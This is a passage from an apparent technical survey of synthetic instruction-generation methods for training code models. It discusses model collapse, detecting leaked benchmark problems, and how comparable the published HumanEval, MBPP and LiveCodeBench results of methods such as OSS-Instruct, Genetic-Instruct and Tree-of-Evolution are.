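Evol-Instruct and Genetic-Instruct reuse their own instructions without retraining the generator. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that repeated rewriting by a fixed model can increase or decrease variety. Losing variety is more of a concern when each student model generates the training data for the next, because common patterns then become more common with every round and rare ones disappear. This process is known as model collapse.

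*SPECTRUM* (2026) reports a coding example in which a model trained on its own unfiltered output for five rounds. Its pass@1 rose while its correct programs became less varied, so pass@1 alone would not have revealed the loss. This loss matters when a model gets many attempts at a hard problem, because a hundred nearly identical programs are hardly better than one. It also matters if the model will generate the next dataset.

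Raising the temperature may not solve this. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's text was more predictable than human writing at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. When each model trained on the previous one's high-temperature output, predictions of human-written text steadily worsened from the first model to the fifth. The paper's own generation method kept prediction quality stable.

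Diversity doesn't always collapse, however. *Formal Disco* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that a computer can check, then trains on the results. The diversity of its programs mostly rose over five rounds. By the end, data from Qwen2.5-Coder was more varied than the seeds from much stronger Claude models on nearly every feature measured. The system is designed to favour an even spread over those same features, so the programs may have become less varied in other ways.

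The theory is also disputed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* cites later analyses that found collapse is severe only under strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. Most code datasets come from one fixed generator and are used to train a different student once, so they avoid the worst case.

### Finding leaked test problems

Test problems can enter generated data through the seeds or because the generator memorized them in training. The simplest defence is to search the data for their text. Wei and colleagues removed OSS-Instruct examples that contained descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, or text from three other benchmarks. This filter removed only nine examples. They conclude that OSS-Instruct is unlikely to add leaks beyond those already in the code it takes its seeds from, which other researchers had cleaned.

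The count of nine is reassuring only about verbatim copies. If the two-numbers problem were in a test set, an exact search would not find the gift-card version, and a student could learn the whole solution from that version. The search would also miss a problem that had been translated or had a few names changed.

Genetic-Instruct looks for paraphrases as follows:

1. An embedding model finds the test problem most similar to each generated problem, across all the benchmarks.
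2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct sees the two problems and decides whether they are the same. Its prompt says to ignore names and minor changes in word order, and to count two problems as the same if they are very similar and produce the same answer.
3. The model judges the pair again in the opposite order, because the order can affect its decision.
4. The program removes the generated problem if either judgment is positive.

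For 7.5 million problems, this requires about 15 million judgments. The procedure can still miss a paraphrase if the embedding model retrieves the wrong test problem. For example, it might match the gift-card problem with a test problem about supermarket discounts, and the judge would correctly label the two as different.

For Code Evol-Instruct, Luo and colleagues searched in the other direction, retrieving the five training examples most similar to each test problem and having GPT-4 decide whether each example was a match. This takes much less computation, with at most 820 judgments for the 164 problems in HumanEval. But if the training data contained 20 paraphrases of one test problem, about 15 would probably remain.

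Du and colleagues removed every generated instruction whose embedding had a similarity above 0.45 to anything in MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, without using a judge. Such a low limit probably discards many harmless instructions, which matters little when there are more than a million. The same limit would do more damage to a programming dataset, because unrelated exercises often look alike.

It is also unclear how similar a training problem can be to a test problem before it should be removed. A problem that asks for three numbers with a given sum is different from the two-numbers problem, but training on it teaches a model most of the solution to both. Evol-Instruct produces this kind of variant, so if a test problem is among the seeds, its rewritten versions may be mistaken for new problems. Removing test problems from the seeds before the first round would reduce this risk, though the generator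 could still produce them from memory.

### Resemblance to HumanEval

Even without leaks, a method might do well on HumanEval just because its training data resembles HumanEval. Wei and colleagues checked for this by matching each training example with the most similar HumanEval problem. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. On average, Code Alpaca, made with a version of Self-Instruct, was the most similar to HumanEval, and OSS-Instruct was the least. The original Code Evol-Instruct data was not public, but an open reproduction was in between.

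The students trained on OSS-Instruct data scored well despite its low similarity to HumanEval, which is evidence that their scores don't simply come from training on data that resembles the benchmark. But a low average can hide leaks. If the 75,000 examples included one close copy of each HumanEval problem, those 164 copies would make up only 0.2% of the data and hardly affect the average. TF-IDF would also miss paraphrases that use different words. About 32,000 of the OSS-Instruct examples are in languages other than Python, which lowers the average without making the Python examples any less similar.

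The check by Luo and colleagues is better suited to finding leaks, because it starts from each HumanEval problem and rates how similar the nearest training example is. It found no rise in similarity over the rounds of Code Evol-Instruct, but this result is also an average. If the nearest examples for 154 problems were rated 3 out of 10 and those for the other ten were exact copies rated 10, the average would be only 3.4, yet memorizing those ten solutions could add 6 percentage points to the score.

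Training on short, self-contained exercises may make student models better at that kind of exercise, even if no training problem matches a test problem. HumanEval would then overstate how much they had improved at other kinds of programming, and neither check can rule this out. The base model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, and instruction tuning could make it easier for the model to reproduce solutions it had memorized. Comparing the tuning data with HumanEval can't detect that.

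## Comparing the methods under matched conditions

A fair comparison of two methods would use the same generator, seeds, student model, amount of data and scoring. Most published scores come from comparing finished models, which often differ in all five.

### Why headline scores cannot rank the methods

OSS-Instruct is a good example. Students trained on its data have scored anywhere from 55.5% to 72.0% on HumanEval+:

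| Student | Generator | Examples | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | ChatGPT | 75,000 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ChatGPT | 75,000 | 60.4% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | ChatGPT | 74,000 | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x22B | 4 million | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | Not stated | 72.0% |

Wei and colleagues, who invented the method, report the first two scores, and SelfCodeAlign, Genetic-Instruct and Tree-of-Evolution report the others. The first three student models were trained on the same published dataset, so the 6-point difference in their scores must come from the models and how each team trained them.

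The choice of generator can matter even more. Wei, Cassano and colleagues ran the SelfCodeAlign procedure with five different generators and trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on each dataset. The model scored 48.8% with data from StarCoder2-3B and 65.2% with data it generated itself.

Even a single model can have several scores on the same benchmark. These are published results for the 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder:

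| Where published | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| *WizardCoder*, average of 200 attempts | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| *WizardCoder*, one attempt | 59.8% | Not given |
| *Magicoder*, one attempt | 51.9% | 61.9% |

The two HumanEval scores that Luo and colleagues report come from the two usual ways of calculating pass@1. The 10-point difference on MBPP probably comes from a different selection of problems, because StarCoder, the base model, shows a similar gap between the two papers (43.6% and 55.1%).

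The 51.9% is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues took it from the leaderboard of EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The leaderboard may have used another release of the smaller model or a different prompt. Stricter scoring doesn't seem to be the reason, because StarCoder has nearly the same HumanEval score in both papers and the larger WizardCoder scores 73.2% in both. The difference between 51.9% and 59.8% is 13 problems, and many claims that one method beats another are based on smaller differences.

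Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) list a score of 19.3% for Hugging Face's OlympicCoder model on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, but the model scored 34.1% when they tested it themselves.

### Five methods with one generator and one student

In the 2025 version of their paper, Majumdar and colleagues compared five methods under much more similar conditions. They used Mixtral 8x22B to generate 4 million examples with each method, then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. Genetic-Instruct, Self-Instruct and Code Evol-Instruct started from the same collection of interview problems, while OSS-Instruct and Inverse-Instruct, which need code, started from 1.4 million Python functions. Each method ran for three rounds, and surplus examples were randomly dropped from the last round. They also removed leaked test problems from every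 dataset.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic-Instruct | 76.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| Self-Instruct | 74.9 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 61.0 | 66.8 |
| Code Evol-Instruct | 72.8 | 62.4 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| OSS-Instruct | 73.3 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| Inverse-Instruct | 59.8 | 49.2 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 41.1 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Genetic-Instruct consistently outperforms the other methods. No other method beats it in any column, but its lead over Self-Instruct is tiny. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the lead is two problems on HumanEval and three on HumanEval+. The MBPP scores are consistent with a set of 378 problems, in which case the lead would be six problems on MBPP and one on MBPP+.

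The standard error of a HumanEval score near 66% is about 3.7 points. Averaging over four columns reduces it only to about 2 points, because the "+" versions reuse the same problems. If two students' results were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 3 points. The true figure is probably lower, since both students attempt the same problems and tend to fail the same ones, but calculating it would require knowing which problems each student solved.

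Training adds noise too. A student trained twice on the same examples in a different order will not score exactly the same, and Majumdar and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the test can't rank the top three methods. The 4-point gap between Genetic-Instruct and OSS-Instruct is more likely to be real because it includes a difference of 21 problems on MBPP+, but those two methods also had different seeds.

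The amount of data mattered more than the choice among the top three methods. Genetic-Instruct averaged 64.8% with 1.5 million examples, 68.0% with 4 million and 69.7% with 7.5 million. With 4 million examples, all three methods did better than Genetic-Instruct did with 1.5 million.

### How faithful the rival versions were

Majumdar and colleagues built all the rival datasets themselves. A matched test required this, but a team usually knows its own method best, and some of their versions of the rival datasets seem to differ from the originals.

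The Genetic-Instruct paper describes Code Evol-Instruct as rewriting only the initial seeds, whereas the original method rewrites the previous round's output. If the paper's version did use only the 512 seeds, its 2,560 possible prompts must have produced an average of about 1,560 examples each to reach 4 million. Such repetitive data would probably not have come within 2.3 points of Genetic-Instruct, so the actual procedure may have been closer to the original method than described.

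The OSS-Instruct version had to get almost three examples out of each function, whereas the original used each code fragment only once.

Inverse-Instruct scored 41.1%, while the untrained Llama model averaged about 45%, so training on 4 million examples made the model worse. The published method starts with code written by GPT-4, but here the answers were presumably functions from GitHub, which were also poor training data in the OSS-Instruct experiments. In the original Inverse-Instruct work, using several instructions for each piece of code was also harmful. The low score probably means that the method suited this setup poorly or was re-implemented poorly, so it is weak evidence against the published method.

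The way Majumdar and colleagues trained or tested the students may also have contributed. They also trained Llama on the 20,000 examples of Code Alpaca, and its average fell to 25.9%. In the WizardCoder experiments, the same dataset raised StarCoder's HumanEval score from about 34% to 45.7%. Llama may have learned an answer format from Code Alpaca that didn't suit the test prompts. If so, a low score in this comparison doesn't necessarily mean a dataset taught the student nothing about programming.

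### Crossover and mutation separately

Majumdar and colleagues also generated 4 million examples with each of Genetic-Instruct's two operations alone:

| Test | Crossover only | Mutation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 74.9 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| MBPP+ | 66.7 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.6 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 61.0 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Average | 66.8 | 66.6 | 68.0 |

Genetic-Instruct's crossover-only scores match the Self-Instruct scores on every test. Two separately generated datasets would be very unlikely to produce matching scores throughout, so both sets of scores appear to come from the same run. If they do, the advantage over Self-Instruct and the benefit of adding mutation to crossover are the same result reported twice. The "Self-Instruct" in the main comparison would also be Genetic-Instruct without mutation, and would probably include the model judge, which the original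 Self-Instruct lacks.

Majumdar and colleagues interpret the results as synergy between mutation and crossover, but the combination clearly beats both only on MBPP, where it solves six more problems than crossover alone. It beats crossover alone by one problem on MBPP+ and only equals mutation alone on HumanEval+.

Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the three datasets were equally good and each average had a modest random error of 1 point, the highest would beat the mean of the other two by about 1.3 points on average, the same as the gap in the table. Although the combination was the expected winner, it would come first one time in three by chance.

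Mutation and crossover may help with different things. Mutation did better on HumanEval and crossover did better on MBPP+, by about ten problems. This would make sense if crossover supplied a wider range of simple tasks and mutation supplied harder ones. Testing this would require several training runs with each operation.

### SelfCodeAlign against distillation

Wei, Cassano and colleagues compared SelfCodeAlign with three kinds of distillation. They trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on 74,000 examples of each:

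| Training data | Model that wrote the answers | Answers tested | HumanEval+ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | No | 59.1% | 97 |
| OSS-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | No | 61.6% | 101 |
| SelfCodeAlign tasks, new answers | GPT-4o | No | 65.9% | 108 |
| SelfCodeAlign | CodeQwen1.5-7B | Yes | 67.1% | 110 |

This comparison matches the student and the amount of data, but not the generator. It also relies on an open reproduction of Code Evol-Instruct.

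The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same tasks. GPT-4o is far better at programming than CodeQwen, yet its untested answers were no more useful than CodeQwen's tested ones. CodeQwen's answers led by two problems, which is much too small a gap to show that they were better. Wei, Cassano and colleagues suggest that a weaker model with more checking can produce better answers than a stronger one. They also argue that a student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

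SelfCodeAlign's lead over OSS-Instruct may come mainly from the tests. In the smaller run without execution filtering, the SelfCodeAlign student scored 61.6%, the same as the OSS-Instruct student. The SelfCodeAlign student had only 27,700 examples, so its tasks may have some advantage too, but there is no direct evidence that SelfCodeAlign's way of writing tasks is better.

### Tree-of-Evolution against single paths

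Luo, Li and colleagues compared Tree-of-Evolution with the two methods it builds on. GPT-4o wrote the data for all three from the same seeds, and the student was always Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Method | HumanEval+ | Problems solved | MBPP+ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Instruct | 72.0% | 118 | 61.9% | 234 |
| Code Evol-Instruct | 77.4% | 127 | 64.8% | 245 |
| Tree-of-Evolution | 80.5% | 132 | 69.8% | 264 |

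The lead over Code Evol-Instruct is only five problems on HumanEval+, but 19 on MBPP+ is harder to dismiss as luck.

Luo, Li and colleagues do not state how many examples the other two methods produced. Tree-of-Evolution made about 75,000 from 5,000 pieces of code, while OSS-Instruct in its original form would have made only 5,000. If the researchers didn't run OSS-Instruct repeatedly, much of its disadvantage could come from having less data. It is also unclear how Code Evol-Instruct could start from code, since it rewrites existing problems. It probably began with problems that GPT-4o had written from the code, which would make it a combination of OSS-Instruct and rewriting.

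The choice of dataset size also favoured Tree-of-Evolution. Luo, Li and colleagues tried four sizes and chose 75,000 because it gave the best overall results on these same two benchmarks. The HumanEval+ score ranged from 76.8% to 81.7% across the four sizes. At the size with the lowest score, Tree-of-Evolution would have been slightly behind Code Evol-Instruct on HumanEval+ but still ahead on MBPP+.

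The choice of generator again affected the results. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o, the student model solved three more HumanEval+ problems and nine more MBPP+ problems, even though GPT-4o itself scores higher on most of the programming tests in the paper. This fits the evidence that student models often learn well from a model in their own family.

### Where the rankings disagree

Four papers compare Code Evol-Instruct with OSS-Instruct, and they split evenly. These are the HumanEval+ scores:

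| Paper | Student | Code Evol-Instruct | OSS-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magicoder* | CodeLlama-Python 7B | 40.9% | 55.5% |
| *SelfCodeAlign* | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| *Genetic Instruct* | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| *Tree-of-Evolution* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.4% | 72.0% |

The results partly follow authorship. Yuxiang Wei is the first author of both papers in which OSS-Instruct, his own method, does better. Ziyang Luo is the first author of *Tree-of-Evolution* and also of *WizardCoder*, which introduced Code Evol-Instruct. This can happen without anyone being unfair, because researchers know the best settings for their own methods and tend to test them under the conditions they designed them for.

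In a test by Majumdar and colleagues, who invented neither method, Code Evol-Instruct is ahead by five problems on HumanEval+ and four on MBPP+, but behind by two on MBPP. That is close to a tie, especially since Genetic-Instruct includes the rewrites from Code Evol-Instruct.

Technical differences may also explain the conflicting results. OSS-Instruct performed better with its published dataset, which draws on tens of thousands of different code fragments. It did worse when researchers had to reuse functions or had only 5,000 pieces of code to start from, which suggests that it needs a large supply of fresh code. In the two papers where it did worse, the same model also wrote the data for both methods, which removes a possible source of unfairness. The student models differ as well. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is much stronger than CodeLlama, and strong students seem to benefit more from hard problems.

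The ranking of Self-Instruct and Code Evol-Instruct is just as unstable. In the WizardCoder experiments, one round of rewriting beat the Code Alpaca seeds by about 10 points on HumanEval. In the Genetic-Instruct test, Self-Instruct averaged 1.1 points higher. One reason may be that Mixtral wrote all the answers in the second test, while a weaker model had written Code Alpaca's. Another may be that the second test's seeds were already interview problems, and making those harder probably helps less than making easy exercises harder.

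### Results on harder problems

A large gain on HumanEval+ can come with only a small gain on LiveCodeBench. SelfCodeAlign raised CodeQwen's HumanEval+ score by 21.4 points, but its score on 400 LiveCodeBench problems rose by only 1.6 points, from 21.8% to 23.4%, or about six more problems solved.

Differences between datasets also shrink on a harder benchmark. Wei, Cassano and colleagues trained CodeQwen on OctoPack, a dataset whose instructions are the notes programmers write about their code changes. The model trained on SelfCodeAlign data scored 16.5 points higher than the OctoPack model on HumanEval+ but only 0.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Much of the gain on the easier benchmark may therefore come from learning the expected form of answer.

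*CodeEvo* also tested the older methods on LiveCodeBench. It reran Code Evol-Instruct with its own seeds and generators but used the published OSS-Instruct data. Training on the OSS-Instruct data lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score. Training on CodeEvo's 17,000 hardest examples left the score unchanged, and only the full CodeEvo dataset raised it. The comparison put OSS-Instruct at a disadvantage because the students were much newer than the ChatGPT model that wrote the OSS-Instruct answers in 2023. A strong student may get worse when it is trained on a weaker model's answers, wherever the tasks come from.

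Wu and colleagues compared their own method with two others on version 5 of LiveCodeBench:

| Examples | Rival method | Rival's score | X-Coder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | SelfCodeAlign, adapted to competition problems | 27.1% | 31.7% |
| 64,000 | EpiCoder, not adapted | 25.4% | 46.3% |

The first comparison is fairer because both methods targeted the same kind of problem, and the gap there is about 12 of 268 problems. The 21-point gap in the second comparison mostly shows that general programming tasks are poor preparation for competitions. X-Coder is an adapted version of EpiCoder, so the result isn't evidence against building problems from features.

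Wu and colleagues don't specify who wrote the solutions for the rival datasets, and the choice of writer could matter more than the tasks. In another of their experiments, two models wrote solutions for the same 200,000 tasks, one with long reasoning and the other with short reasoning. Students trained on the long reasoning scored 60.3%, and those trained on the short reasoning scored 43.1%.

Wu and colleagues also compared generated tasks with real ones. OpenCodeReasoning has about 28,000 real competition problems with roughly 26 solutions each. A student model trained on it scored 53.6%, compared with 52.5% for one trained on 25,000 X-Coder tasks with eight solutions each. With 200,000 different X-Coder tasks and one solution each, the score rose to 60.3%. New tasks also helped more than extra solutions when the number of examples was held at 64,000. This supports the emphasis on variety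 in all these methods.

Each of these comparisons comes from a team with its own method to promote, so none is independent. The only test that includes Self-Instruct, Code Evol-Instruct, OSS-Instruct and Genetic-Instruct uses HumanEval and MBPP rather than LiveCodeBench. The differences between the methods in that test are small and may not carry over to harder problems.

### The methods side by side

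The scale in this table is the size of the main dataset in each method's original paper. The last column gives the use of each method best supported by evidence, which is sometimes narrower than the use its authors propose.

| Method | Seed needed | Source of variety | Source of difficulty | Correctness check | Reported scale | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 written tasks | Changing mix of examples in the prompt | None | Surface rules | 82,000 | Teaching an untuned model to answer requests |
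| Evol-Instruct | 52,000 existing instructions | The seeds and a prompt for rarer tasks | Five rewriting prompts | Surface rules | 250,000 | Improving a set of simple general instructions |
| Code Evol-Instruct | 20,000 programming tasks | Mostly the seeds | Five rewrites for code | None reported | 78,000 | One round of rewriting on simple exercises |
| OSS-Instruct | 80,000 code fragments | A different fragment in each prompt | None | Surface rules | 75,000 | Tuning a base model when public code is plentiful |
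| Inverse-Instruct | 110,000 examples with good code | New descriptions of the same code | None | Model judge | 90,000 | A small extra gain from an existing dataset |
| SelfCodeAlign | 250,000 filtered functions | Concepts from real code | A difficulty level in the prompt | Tests by the same model | 74,000 | Tuning a code model without a stronger teacher |
| Tree-of-Evolution | 5,000 pieces of code | Branching and a diversity score | Prompts and a difficulty score | None | 75,000 | A compact dataset from a strong generator |
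| Genetic-Instruct | 512 interview problems | Crossover from a growing pool | The five rewrites for code | Parser and model judge | 7.5 million | Millions of short problems from few seeds |
| X-Coder | Features from 10,000 competition solutions | New combinations of features | Competition-style prompts | Voting among eight solutions | 200,000 | Training on competition problems |
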